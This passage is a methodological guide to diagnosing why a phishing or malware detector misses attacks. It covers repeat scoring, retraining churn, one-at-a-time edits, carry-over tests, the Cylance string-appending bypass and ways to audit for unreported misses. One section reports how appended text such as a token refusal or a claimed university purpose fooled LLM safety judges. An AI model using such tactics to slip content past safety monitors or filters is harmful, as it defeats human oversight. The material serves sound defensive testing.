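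Fifty misses out of fifty do not prove that the filter will miss the invoice forever. Let $q$ be the probability that it catches the invoice on any one scoring. The probability of fifty misses in a row is then $(1-q)^{50}$. To find the largest $q$ that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this equal to 5% and solve for $q$. For $n$ scorings,

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

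The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three. If something has not happened in $n$ independent trials, its probability is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Here $3/50$ is 6%, so the filter's probability of missing the invoice is above about 94%.

An observed flip rate of zero doesn't show that the true rate is zero. Li and colleagues report a 95% interval of exactly 0 to 0 for Llama Guard 3's flip rate on phishing, but they used the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, and resampling only zeros can only give more zeros. If each of the 200 emails is counted once, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.5% for the share of such emails that would change verdict in a repeat test of this kind. That is still far too little to explain a 62% effect.

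The second mail was missed in 3 of 50 scorings, so the best estimate of its miss probability is 6%. With so few misses, the textbook approximation for a 95% interval fails, giving an impossible negative lower end (−0.6% to 12.6%). An exact interval, calculated from the binomial distribution of misses in 50 independent scorings, runs from about 1% to 17%. If the miss probability were at the lower end, three or more misses would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

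It would be easy to file the second mail under bad luck. But an attacker can send it more than once. If each sending independently gets through with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ sendings does is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 6%, the chance of at least one miss in twenty tries is $1 - 0.94^{20}$, or 71%. Because $p$ is uncertain, that chance could be as low as 22% or as high as 97%. Even a chance miss can be useful to an attacker who can retry freely, so the team will have to judge later how many retries its other defences would allow.

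All these calculations assume that the scorings are independent and that $p$ stays the same. The fifty misses of the invoice might amount to only one observation. If the model is deterministic and nothing about the server changed during the test, the 49 rescorings after the first added no information, and the rule of three gives no useful bound. The miss probability is 100% under those conditions and unknown under any others, so the repeats should cover different hours and machines.

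The formula for repeated sendings can overstate or understate an attacker's chance. Suppose the filter misses the second mail only when the server is busiest, during 6% of the week, and then misses it every time. If an attacker sent twenty copies within the same minute, at a random moment, the chance of at least one getting through would be 6%, not 71%. Twenty copies sent at random times over a week would come close to the formula, but an attacker who worked out which hours were busy would need only one copy. The chance is also lower than the formula suggests if the filter scores a mail to twenty employees just once, or if it blocks the sender after catching the first copy. The team can check for such patterns by looking at when the three misses occurred, since misses at scattered times fit the formula's assumption of independence better than three in a row.

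### Retraining the model

Scoring an input repeatedly tests only one trained model. Training involves chance, so another run on the same data would produce a model that makes somewhat different mistakes. A neural network starts from random internal settings and sees its training examples in random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. Prediction churn is the share of inputs on which two separately trained versions disagree.

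*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) measured churn in image classifiers that differed only in such accidents. On a standard collection of small pictures, two versions with about 94% accuracy disagreed on 5.7% of the pictures. Among the pictures that a given version got wrong, they disagreed on 54%. So one version often didn't repeat the other's mistake, though it could make a different one, because there were ten possible labels. When a detector has only two verdicts, any disagreement about a missed attack means that the other version catches it, so the 54% doesn't carry over directly.

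Retraining with the same seeds does not always reproduce the same model. Bhojanapalli and colleagues held every source of randomness constant and got identical models on ordinary processors. On graphics processors, which most training uses, the models still disagreed on 3.7% of pictures. A team that wants to retest the deployed model therefore needs a saved copy of it.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained networks 60,000 times with the same recipe. Error rates differed between pictures. One picture was labeled correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. The networks' mistakes on different pictures were also nearly independent. In 21.8% of the runs, the network labeled both pictures correctly, close to the 22.0% expected if the mistakes were independent. On this evidence, a single wrong answer from a fully trained network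 is almost no indication that it is worse than others trained the same way.

The result did not hold when the test pictures differed systematically from the training pictures. Some networks then really were better than others. This exception matters for security because new attacks differ from the training data almost by definition. One version of a detector might therefore fail on a whole kind of attack that another version handles well, so a miss by only one version could still be part of a blind spot in that version.

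Training data can vary as well as seeds. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) resampled each training set by drawing examples from it at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new set was the same size as the original. Each new set therefore repeats some examples and leaves out about 37% of the originals. On nine chemistry datasets, pairs of models trained this way disagreed on 8.0 to 21.8% of the test cases, although their accuracy differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average.

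Changing seeds alone would have missed much of this. Averaging five networks trained on the same data with different seeds hardly reduced disagreement between resampled versions on most datasets. Averaging five networks trained on different resamples cut it by 40 to 54%. On the three most unbalanced datasets, verdicts on the rarer class were two to four times less stable than those on the common one. Attacks are the rarer class in most security data, so verdicts on them may be less stable too. But these training sets had between 304 and 4,658 examples, far fewer than a commercial mail filter uses, so the percentages for such a filter will probably differ.

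To apply both methods to a missed attack, the team trains perhaps ten versions of the model with new seeds and ten on resampled data, then scores the saved input with each.

| New seeds | Resampled data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all versions miss it | Nearly all miss it | Something the versions share, such as their features, wrong labels or a gap in the data |
| Nearly all versions miss it | Some catch it | The verdict depends on a few training examples |
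| Some versions catch it | Some catch it | The input is a close call that accidents of training decide |

The first row points most strongly to a blind spot, but it doesn't identify the cause or show that any other attack shares it. Ten misses by ten versions show only that more than about 74% of such versions would miss the input, by the exact form of the rule of three.

The team must keep the fake invoice and any near-copies out of the training data, or the new versions may catch it simply because they were trained on it. Many companies add reported misses to their training data, so the invoice may already be there. The team should also set each version's threshold to give the same rate of false alarms, because the scores of two versions may not be on the same scale. Resampled versions are trained on fewer distinct attacks than the deployed model, so they may miss more attacks of every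 kind. The team should therefore compare how often they miss the invoice with how often they miss attacks overall. A customer who can't retrain a vendor's model could ask the vendor for results from older versions, but those versions differ in data and design as well as by chance.

A team that can train only one extra version can still find many of the unstable verdicts. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked test cases by how strongly two versions disagreed. The top 30% contained 48 to 83% of all the verdict changes that further retraining would bring, depending on the dataset. However, this method misses any blind spot that every version shares, because the versions don't disagree there.

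If only the deployed version misses the invoice, the miss looks like an accident of training and may well disappear at the next update. Until then, it is as useful to an attacker as any other miss, because the attacker only has to get past the deployed model.

The update will also bring new misses. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, 2025) studied detectors regularly updated with new data. After an update, up to 3 to 6% of the malware that the previous version had caught went undetected. Accuracy figures can hide these misses because they show only the net change. If an update fixes errors on 5% of inputs and introduces errors on another 4%, accuracy rises by one point. Ghiani and colleagues note that fixed signatures would still stop exact copies of the old malware, but not slightly modified ones. An attacker who keeps old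 attacks and tries altered copies after each update may find that some work again.

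## Change the missed input, then try the same feature on other attacks

The repeat scorings show that the filter reliably misses the fake invoice, but not which part of the mail is responsible. It could be the quoted business conversation, the attachment, the sender, the layout or the wording. Real invoice fraud combines similar features. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign of more than a million mails, sent between 3 and 5 August, that asked accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000 for a software subscription. The mail began with a forged approval from an executive at the recipient's company, followed by an itemised invoice with the vendor's branding and then a made-up conversation between executives of the two firms. The campaign shows that attackers already write such conversations, but it isn't evidence that a quoted conversation gets mail past a filter, because Microsoft detected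 it.

Comparing many real attacks doesn't separate their features well, because phishers use several at once. In *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025) related ten ways of disguising a mail's content to the scores that SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, gave 386 phishing mails reported by people in France in 2024. With the other nine techniques held constant, mails that used an encoding called Base64 scored about 1.9 points lower than mails that didn't. (The published coefficient is −0.97, but the analysis codes presence as +1 and absence as −1, so the difference is twice that.) The encoding might hide content from the filter, or phishers who encode their text might be better at other things that nobody measured. Dalmiere and colleagues warn that they found associations, not causes, and that their method assumes the effects add up. An experiment can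 test for causation by changing one feature and leaving everything else alone.

### Remove one feature at a time

The team makes one copy of the saved raw mail for each candidate feature and changes only that feature in the copy. It then scores each copy several times on a test system with the original model version and threshold. With only one score per copy, a verdict that flipped by chance could be mistaken for an effect of the change.

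An edit meant to change one feature can change others too. Many emails have a DKIM signature, a cryptographic signature that shows whether the message has changed since it left the sender's server. Editing the signed text makes the signature invalid, so if the model uses the signature's validity as a feature, every edited copy differs from the original in two ways. The team can measure this side effect by changing only a date in another copy. Deleting the conversation also makes the email much shorter, so the team needs a further copy in which random text of the same length replaces the conversation.

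These are the results for the fake invoice, with invented scores and a threshold of 0.50:

| Version of the fake invoice | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.22 | Miss |
| One date changed | 0.22 | Miss |
| Different supplier name and sender address | 0.24 | Miss |
| Attachment's text moved into the mail | 0.27 | Miss |
| Plain layout | 0.19 | Miss |
| Payment request reworded | 0.35 | Miss |
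| Conversation removed | 0.81 | Flag |
| Conversation replaced with random text | 0.76 | Flag |

The verdicts alone point to the conversation as the cause of the miss. The scores also show that the wording has some influence and that the mail's length has very little. If a product displays only verdicts, the team can get some of this information by shortening the conversation in steps and noting how much they have to remove before the model flags the mail.

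A verdict is especially misleading when the original score is close to the threshold. If the invoice had scored 0.49, almost any edit might have pushed it over, and an engineer who stopped at the first successful one could have blamed the layout or the date. The team should therefore test every change on the list, even after one flips the verdict. Similarly, when someone has altered an attack until it escapes detection, some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the escape. In *MAB-Malware*, Song, Li and colleagues (2020) automatically altered malware until it escaped, then removed the redundant changes and found that usually only one or two mattered.

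Every copy also has to remain a working attack. If the team deletes the bank details from an email, the victim can no longer pay the attacker, and the model is right to let it through. A colleague who doesn't know what the team changed can judge whether the recipient could still fall for the email. Changing one byte can stop malware from running, so somebody has to run each altered file in an isolated environment.

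### Features that act together

Single removals can fail to find anything when two features can each hide the attack alone. Whichever one the team removes, the other is still there. To detect this, the team scores four versions of the mail, with both features, with each one alone and with neither. *Compound Prompt Constraints* gives the standard vocabulary for such designs. In full, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) defines a main effect as the average influence of one factor, and an interaction as the amount by which the joint influence of several factors differs from the sum of their individual effects. If $s_{11}$ is the score with both features present, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the scores with one of them, and $s_{00}$ the score with neither, the interaction is

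$$I = s_{00} - s_{10} - s_{01} + s_{11}.$$

Another invented email is a fake delivery notice with a long legal footer and a link to a well-known file-sharing site. The threshold is again 0.50.

| | Footer kept | Footer removed |
|---|---|---|
| File-sharing link kept | 0.20 (miss) | 0.43 (miss) |
| Link replaced | 0.33 (miss) | 0.60 (flag) |

Removing the footer triples the odds, $s/(1-s)$, from 0.25 to 0.75, replacing the link doubles them to 0.5, and doing both multiplies them by six to 1.5. Each change multiplies the odds by the same factor with or without the other, so the interaction $I$ is zero on the logarithm of the odds. The verdicts suggest a strong interaction only because neither change alone takes the score past the threshold. The calculation uses odds because a score confined between 0 and 1 has little room to change near either end, which can itself create apparent interactions.

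If the two features were true substitutes, removing either alone would leave the score at 0.20, and removing both would raise it to, say, 0.80. When the effects add up instead, the team should look for other features that lower the score by about as much as the footer does, because an attacker could use any of them in its place.

Li and colleagues report a real case of overlap. They added text imitating a moderation service's verdict to phishing mails. Of the mails Jev had originally flagged, 19% got past it with one forged verdict, 24% with a different one, and 29% with both. If each verdict had worked on separate mails, the total would have been 43%, so they probably hid many of the same ones. The exact overlap is uncertain because Jev had flagged only about 62 of the 100 phishing mails, and 29% of 62 is about 18 mails.

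Five suspected features make ten pairs to test, and a design that covers every combination needs 32 versions of the mail. Scoring them is quick, but keeping each one a plausible attack takes more work. So does interpreting the results, because some apparent interactions will be due to chance. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) tested all combinations of four features of a system that looks up documents before answering. Of eleven interactions, one had a 95% interval that excluded zero, about what chance alone would produce, and that interaction shrank when other models graded the answers. A poor measure can also create apparent interactions. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) shows that one measure used in audits of language models is positive on average even when the effects of two attributes simply add together. The measure also misses many real interactions.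 A team that finds an interaction on one mail should repeat the four versions on several others before believing it.

### The carry-over test

The model catches the invoice when the conversation is removed, but adding a conversation to other attacks might not hide them. The model may have learned something about this invoice template that only matters when a conversation follows it. In a carry-over test, the team adds the suspected feature to attacks the model normally catches and counts how many it then misses.

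The invented company draws 200 phishing mails at random from those its filter has caught. It scores three versions of each mail with the same model and threshold, mixing the order so that a change on the server can't affect one version more than another.

| Version of the same 200 mails (invented figures) | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resent unchanged | 4 | 2.0% |
| With random text of equal length | 9 | 4.5% |
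| With a quoted business conversation | 58 | 29.0% |

With the unchanged repeats as the baseline, the effect of the conversation is 29% minus 2%, or 27 percentage points.

To check that the 27 points aren't chance, the team uses the fact that each mail appears in both versions.

| | Missed with conversation | Flagged with conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed unchanged | 3 | 1 |
| Flagged unchanged | 55 | 141 |

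The 144 mails with the same verdict in both versions contain no evidence about the direction of the effect. Among the other 56, the conversation turned a catch into a miss 55 times and a miss into a catch once. If it had no effect, each of these 56 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. This is the McNemar test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 55 to 1, in either direction, is

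$$p = \frac{2\,(1+56)}{2^{56}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-15}.$$

Because the test compares each mail with itself, the result can't be due to phishers who quote conversations writing better mails. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect. A 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the same four numbers, runs from about 21 to 33 points.

The unchanged repeats are essential to the paired test too. The team chose these mails because the model had caught them, so if it had compared the conversation version with the original verdicts, every difference would have been a new miss. Noise alone would then have produced a split like 10 against 0.

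### What the random text rules out

Most of the effect can't come from anything the random text shares with the conversation, such as the extra length, the broken seal, or a filter that reads only the first part of a long mail. The random text increased misses from 4 to 9, while the conversation increased them to 58. The evidence that the random text had any effect is strongest if the nine misses include all four from the unchanged version. In that case, five mails were missed only with the random text and none only without it, which gives a $p$ of about 0.06. So length may have a small effect or none. For the difference between 58 and 9, $p$ is below one in a billion even if the two sets have no mail in common.

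However, a filter may treat random text as suspicious, which could cancel out some of the benefit the attacker gets from length. Some additions do make a model stricter. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed sentences to harmful chatbot replies and sent them to automatic safety judges. When they appended a moralising paragraph, the judge Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict from safe to unsafe on 16 replies, and from unsafe to safe on none.

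The control also doesn't show whether the added text has to be a conversation. Any ordinary business prose might work as well, just as coherent text of any sort hid Biswas's hijacking instructions from one detector while padding didn't. Two phishing studies suggest this is a serious possibility. *CyberCane* (2026) appended legitimate mail text to every phishing mail in a test set. With an equal length of added text, a version of its detector that scores the whole mail at once caught only 25 to 85% of the phishing, depending on the setting. *PhishSigma++* (2026) padded phishing mails with harmless text, which made up as much as 80% of the body, and kept the headers and links so that the attacks still worked. Detectors that relied mainly on wording collapsed, whereas the share of phishing caught by one built on relations between items such as senders and links fell by less than a percentage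 point. The company should therefore add a fourth version with other business text, such as a product announcement, of the same length as the conversation. If that hides as many mails as the conversation does, the blind spot covers much more than replies between colleagues.

The added conversation has to be one an attacker could write. Real threads from the company's own mailboxes are unsuitable because they have technical headers and indentation that a forger may not reproduce, and a model might react to those details. Microsoft's analysts noticed that the forged thread in the August campaign lacked the header details of a genuine forwarded mail, and that its older messages weren't indented. The team should also write several different conversations, since with only one it can't tell whether a changed result comes from adding a conversation or from that particular text.

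### A current example with the same design

The main experiment by Zhou and colleagues is effectively a carry-over test. They took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from a public collection, then added six short texts to the harmful replies and three others to the refusals. A program checked that each original reply was preserved byte for byte. Eight judges scored the replies with and without the additions. For most judges, the researchers also measured the judge's own flip rate by having it score the unchanged replies again.

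| Judge | Added text | Correct "unsafe" verdicts lost | Changes to "safe" against changes to "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | A token refusal, then a "hypothetically" | 19.9% | 58 against 2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | A claim that the text is for a university course | 12.3% | 34 against 1 |

(This 58 matches the invented one by coincidence.) Both results remained statistically significant after a correction for testing nine texts on each judge. On another judge, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, no addition reversed more than 0.3% of the correct verdicts on harmful replies, and on Claude Haiku 4.5 none reversed more than 0.4%, so the weakness depends on the judge as well as the text.

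The researchers also rescored the altered replies, a step a security team could easily forget. GPT-4o-mini's three verdicts disagreed on 10% of the replies with the token refusal, compared with 0.5% of the unchanged ones. Even so, taking the majority of three verdicts only reduced the loss from 19.9% to 18.2%, so most of these misses would recur if the judge were asked again.

These results don't identify which part of the added text matters. The first addition contains both a refusal and a hypothetical framing, and the second combines a university with an authorised security exercise. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the components and that they didn't vary the length or position of the text. They also have no equivalent of the random-text control. A two-by-two test of the refusal and the hypothetical framing would answer part of the question and should be cheap,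 since the whole study cost under $10 in model provider fees.

### Samples that are too alike

The McNemar test treats the 200 mails as 200 independent pieces of evidence. Phishing arrives in campaigns, however, and mails from one campaign share a template. If the conversation hides one of them, it probably hides its siblings. The usual correction divides the number of mails $n$ by a factor that depends on the average campaign size $m$ and the correlation $\rho$ between the results within a campaign:

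$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If the 200 mails came from 20 campaigns of ten mails each, with a correlation of 0.5 between mails in the same campaign, they would provide only about as much information as 36 independent mails. The direction of the effect would hardly be in doubt, but the interval of 21 to 33 points would be much too narrow. In the worst case, all 58 misses could come from a few templates, and the team would have found a weakness tied to those templates. Taking one mail per campaign or reporting the result for each campaign separately avoids most of these problems.

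In Zhou and colleagues' data, the token refusal's success rate varied widely with the kind of reply. It fooled GPT-4o-mini, the judge, on 39% of the harmful replies from one chatbot, 8% of those from another, and none of the 17 about malware and hacking. A test set with more malware and hacking replies would have lowered the average and made the judge look more reliable. The 200 mails should therefore include different kinds of phishing, and both mails the model caught easily and ones it barely caught. Mails just above the threshold need only a small push to get past the model, so a sample full of them exaggerates the conversation's effect.

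### Cylance, 2019

The best-known carry-over result in security involves CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network. It fits the case Hoffman mentions, in which added character sequences made a commercial model accept malware. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how two researchers at the Sydney company reverse-engineered the product. The model scored each program file from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless), using about 7,000 features. Many of these depended on strings, the readable text inside a file. Almost anyone can add text to a program, while changing its structure without breaking it is difficult.

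The researchers suspected that the model favoured the strings of certain harmless programs that had once caused false alarms. They appended strings from one such program to known malware and changed nothing else. The score of Mimikatz, a widely used password-stealing tool, rose from −852 to 999. The trick also worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019, as listed by the Center for Internet Security. The researchers then tried 384 malicious files from online collections. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), adding the strings raised the average score from −0.92 to 0.63, on a scale from −1 to 1, and got about 84% of the files past the model. When the researchers added the strings several times, the share rose to 88.54%, or 340 of the 384.

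Skylight's account doesn't describe a control test that added neutral strings of equal size, but other evidence largely makes up for this. The researchers cut the added text down to the strings that the model used, and the bypass still worked, so the amount of text can't have been the main cause. The shift in the average score was also far too large to be ordinary variation between scorings. The researchers then ran modified files on machines with the product switched on, which confirmed that the malware still worked and that no other part of the product stopped it.

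BlackBerry (2019), which had bought Cylance earlier that year, confirmed the weakness but denied that the bypass was universal. It said the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". The denial is literally correct, since even Skylight's best attempt left 44 of the 384 files detected. BlackBerry's description of the model as one component among several is less convincing, because Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, told Vice that the AI took precedence over the product's signatures and fixed rules. He conceded that the company might have "overestimated the goodness" of some attributes of harmless files.

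The company's own tests produced a success rate of 50%, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws. BlackBerry's statement includes neither this figure nor any details of the test, so outsiders can't tell whether the company used different malware, different strings or a stricter definition of success. The CERT Coordination Center considered the difference unimportant for defenders, because at either rate an attacker would need little effort to find a file that worked. A carry-over rate depends on the set of attacks tested, so two honestly run tests can differ by this much.

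BlackBerry announced a repair in three parts on 21 July 2019, three days after the disclosure:

1. Controls in the component that reads the file, to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score.
2. Changes to the model, to detect when certain features have a disproportionate weight.
3. Removal of the features that were easiest to tamper with.

The first two parts target manipulation in general, and the third reduces the number of features an attacker can use. The CERT Coordination Center expected the repair to stop Skylight's particular strings and make similar ones harder to find, but said it was unclear whether it covered all similar easy methods. It thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering, because researchers had fooled neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition. It said it knew of no public evidence on whether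 the structure of program files makes tampering harder. It advised customers to add other layers of detection.

Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, told Vice that it might be hard to retrain the model without bringing back the false alarms on legitimate programs that favouring those strings had prevented. Permeh expected retraining to be quick. The vendor's statement to the CERT Coordination Center called the flaw "fully remediated", but on 7 September Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. The vendor had told the researchers that the business edition was fixed, but they could not check this. A customer with a saved set of altered files could have checked by running them through its own copy of the business edition.

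## Look for other misses of the same kind

The carry-over test shows that a quoted conversation would get many phishing emails past the filter, but not whether phishers are already quoting conversations this way. To find out, the company has to look for misses that nobody has noticed. The misses it knows about are a poor guide to those, because they include only the ones somebody noticed.

Employees mostly report mails that look suspicious, so they are less likely to report a fake invoice that includes a plausible exchange between two managers. Suppose they report 30% of the ordinary phishing mails that the filter misses, but only 5% of those with a quoted conversation. (All figures for the company are again invented.) Of last month's 200 misses, the team would hear about 44 ordinary ones and three with a conversation. Conversation mails would make up 6% of the known misses, although they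 account for 26.5% of all misses. Reports can also make a type of miss seem more common than it is. After a warning about fake invoices, employees will report more of them even if the filter misses no more than before.

### Finding the misses nobody reported

A random audit avoids this bias. People label a random sample of the mails the filter let through, without seeing the scores. But misses are rare. If the filter let through a million mails last month, its 200 misses are one in 5,000, so an audit of 5,000 mails would find one on average and none 37% of the time. The company's audit finds none. That result is still useful, because by the rule of three there were probably fewer than 600 misses that month. But the team would have to read about 50,000 mails to collect even ten misses and see what they have in common.

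The team can sample some mails more heavily than others and correct for it afterwards, so that a miss found among mails sampled at one in ten counts as ten misses. In Biswas's tests, most of the missed attacks scored close to zero, so sampling mainly from scores just under the threshold would overlook most of them. A suspected feature can be a better guide, though plenty of legitimate mail may have it too. If a fifth of the passed mails contain a long quoted conversation, that leaves 200,000 to read. The company narrows these down by comparing each conversation with its own mail archive, which should contain any real thread that the recipient took part in. About 2,000 mails have no match, mostly because somebody forwarded a thread from outside. Two employees read these in a week and find 53 phishing mails. This check would miss an attacker who takes over a mailbox and replies within a real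 thread.

Other misses come to light later, when a supplier complains about an unpaid bill or a vendor adds a linked site to its blocklist. A team that has kept its old mail can go back and relabel it. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *EMBER2024* to collect malware that had initially got past about 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files. For 64 weeks from September 2023, they saved the verdicts on new files within 24 hours of upload and looked the files up again at least 90 days later. They found 6,315 files that no product had flagged at first but that at least five unrelated products flagged in a scan 30 or more days after the upload.

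Relabelling can only find malware that some product eventually detects. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file harmless if no product flagged it in the later scan, and discarded files with only a few detections. They would therefore have labelled as harmless any malware that every product still missed, and a model trained on those labels would learn to let it through.

The researchers then tested their own classifiers, built from decision trees, on these 6,315 evasive files. The classifier for all file types had caught 94.48% of ordinary new malware while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files. It had scored a random piece of ordinary malware above a random harmless file 99.7% of the time. For the evasive files, this figure (the ROC AUC) fell to 95.4%, so the classifier put a pair in the wrong order about fifteen times as often. The PR AUC, which summarises over all thresholds how many of the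 flagged files are really malicious, fell from 0.997 to 0.572. Joyce and colleagues consider it the more informative measure, but it also falls when malware is rarer. Malware made up half of the ordinary test files but only 2% of the files in the evasive test, so part of the drop would have happened even if the evasive malware had been as easy to detect as the ordinary malware.

The choice of measure matters even more in a comparison between kinds of file. These are the results of the classifiers trained for a single format:

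| Evasive files | Share of malware in the test | PR AUC | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| .NET programs | 2.6% | 0.854 | 0.987 |
| 64-bit Windows programs | 1.3% | 0.465 | 0.950 |
| Android apps | 1.1% | 0.237 | 0.910 |
| PDF documents | 11.8% | 0.784 | 0.907 |

Evasive PDFs look fairly easy to catch when judged by PR AUC, while Android apps look nearly impossible. By ROC AUC, the two are about equally hard to catch, with PDFs slightly harder. A team looking for the kind of attack its model misses most should compare miss rates at one fixed threshold, because those rates don't depend on how common each kind is.

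### Using a second detector

The EMBER2024 result also bears on another way to find misses, which is to run a second detector over everything the first one let through. The researchers' classifier had no part in the original verdicts, yet it did worst on files that the antivirus products had missed. Novelty doesn't explain this well. On 2,709 files from malware families absent from its training data, it reached a PR AUC of 0.899, even though malware was rarer in that test. So an attack that gets past one detector is more likely to get past another. (The classifier had learned from the antivirus products' labels, which may have taught it some of their mistakes.)

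A second detector is most useful if it relies on different information. If the first one analyzes wording, the second might check whether the sender and recipient have been in contact before. Someone then has to check the mails it flags. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would flag about 10,000 of the million mails that the first detector passed, and at most 200 of those would be real misses.

Using more detectors helps, but it doesn't eliminate the problem of shared mistakes. *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2018) estimates the error rates of antivirus products from their verdicts, without true labels. With 47 products, it estimated that one of them, Kaspersky, had a false-positive rate of 18.7%. With only four popular products, the estimate was 5.8%, perhaps because those four tend to make the same mistakes. The study treats the 47-product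 estimate as the truth, but an error shared by nearly all the products would distort that estimate too.

### Estimating how many are still missing

A team with two separate lists of misses can estimate how many misses are on neither list. Biologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have marks. *Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied the method to two large collections of reported phishing sites.

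Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the lengths of the lists, $b$ the number of misses on both, and $N$ the unknown total. If being on one list has no bearing on being on the other, the second list should contain the same share of the first list's misses as of all misses, so $b/n_1 \approx n_2/N$ and

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{b}.$$

At the company, one list comes from employees' reports and the other from a second detector. That detector catches 40% of the ordinary misses but only 10% of those with a conversation.

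| Missed phishing mails (invented figures) | True number | Reported | Second detector | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 147 | 44 | 59 | 18 | 144 |
| With a quoted conversation | 53 | 3 | 5 | 0 | None |
| All | 200 | 47 | 64 | 18 | 167 |

The estimate for ordinary misses is almost right. The estimate for all misses is 33 too low because employees and the second detector both tend to overlook the conversation mails, which add many misses to the true total without adding any to the overlap between what the two caught. The method therefore undercounts when a blind spot is hard for everyone to see, which is when the team most needs a good count. Estimating each kind of miss separately doesn't help, because the conversation mails have no overlap and the formula would divide by zero.

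The estimate can also be far too high. If the company deletes reported mails before the second detector runs, for example, the lists will hardly overlap. According to *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), the method is known to fail when the lists depend on each other, and every version needs some assumption about that dependence that the data cannot test. With three or more lists, a team can model the dependence between pairs, but it then has to assume something about all the lists together. When both lists favour the easy cases, as they usually will in security, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

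### Kinds named in advance

To see whether the misses form a blind spot, the team has to sort attacks into kinds and compare the miss rate for each kind. It can define the kinds beforehand or use an algorithm to suggest them.

Biometric testers name them beforehand. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 30107-3, is the international standard for testing whether a fingerprint reader or face check can tell a real person from a fake, such as a silicone finger. It sorts fakes into species. Fakes of one species share a production method but copy different people, like a set of false fingerprints made in the same way from the same material. The attack presentation classification error rate, or APCER, is the share of presentations of one species that the detector accepts as genuine. In other words, it is the miss rate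 for one kind of attack. The standard also defines a figure for the most successful species available to an attacker with a given level of knowledge, skill, resources and motivation, which it calls the attack potential:

$$\text{APCER}_{AP} = \max_{s}\ \text{APCER}_s.$$

An attacker who can choose the kind of attack faces the highest miss rate for any species, not the weighted average. ISO/IEC gives an example with ten species of fake. System A detects every fake of nine species but none of the tenth, or 90% overall. System B detects 85% of each species. A has the better average but is less secure, because its highest miss rate is 100%, compared with 15% for B, and anyone who learns about the tenth species can get in every time. A would be more secure than B if something else reliably kept the tenth species out.

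Busch, who leads one of the ISO/IEC working groups on biometrics, advises in his slides *Presentation Attack Detection* (2024) against the usual summary measures that combine misses and false alarms into one number. He suggests fixing the miss rate for the worst species at, say, 5% and reporting the resulting false-alarm rate. A mail team could do the same with its own list of kinds to see how much legitimate mail it would lose by protecting against the worst one. Certification schemes set limits in a similar way. The FIDO Alliance is an industry body for secure login, and the revision history in its *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025) lists limits of 15% and 7% for two levels introduced in 2021. These limits apply to the rate at which the complete system accepts impostors, which ISO also defines for one species at a time.

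A list of attack types covers only the attacks that somebody thought of. ISO/IEC notes that small changes in age, thickness, moisture or mixture can affect a fake fingerprint, so a tester could easily define tens of thousands of species, or types of fake, from current materials. Testing them all would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results still wouldn't apply to the next new material. A more skilled tester might also get a higher miss rate from the same species.

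Chance also affects the highest measured miss rate. If ten species all had a true miss rate of 15% and a laboratory presented each one 100 times, the highest measured rate would typically be about 20%. Testing more species would tend to push it higher.

### Groups found by algorithm

Since about 2020, researchers have developed algorithms that look for kinds nobody has named. They search for error groups, which are sets of similar inputs with an unusually high miss rate. The research literature calls them slices. PlaneSpot is a simple example, from Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. Applied to a mail filter, it would work like this:

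1. Take all the known phishing mails from one period, both caught and missed. Without the caught ones there is no miss rate.
2. Represent each mail as a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, so that similar mails have similar vectors. PlaneSpot uses the numbers that the tested model itself calculates just before its final score.
3. Compress each vector to two numbers, so that each mail becomes a point on a map, with similar mails close together.
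4. Add the model's score, multiplied by a weight $w$, as a third coordinate, and cluster the points. If $w$ is zero, the clusters take no account of errors. If it is very large, all the misses end up together whether they are alike or not.
5. Rank the clusters by miss rate times number of misses. A cluster with 53 misses among 200 mails would get 14.0, and one with three among 20 would get 0.45.
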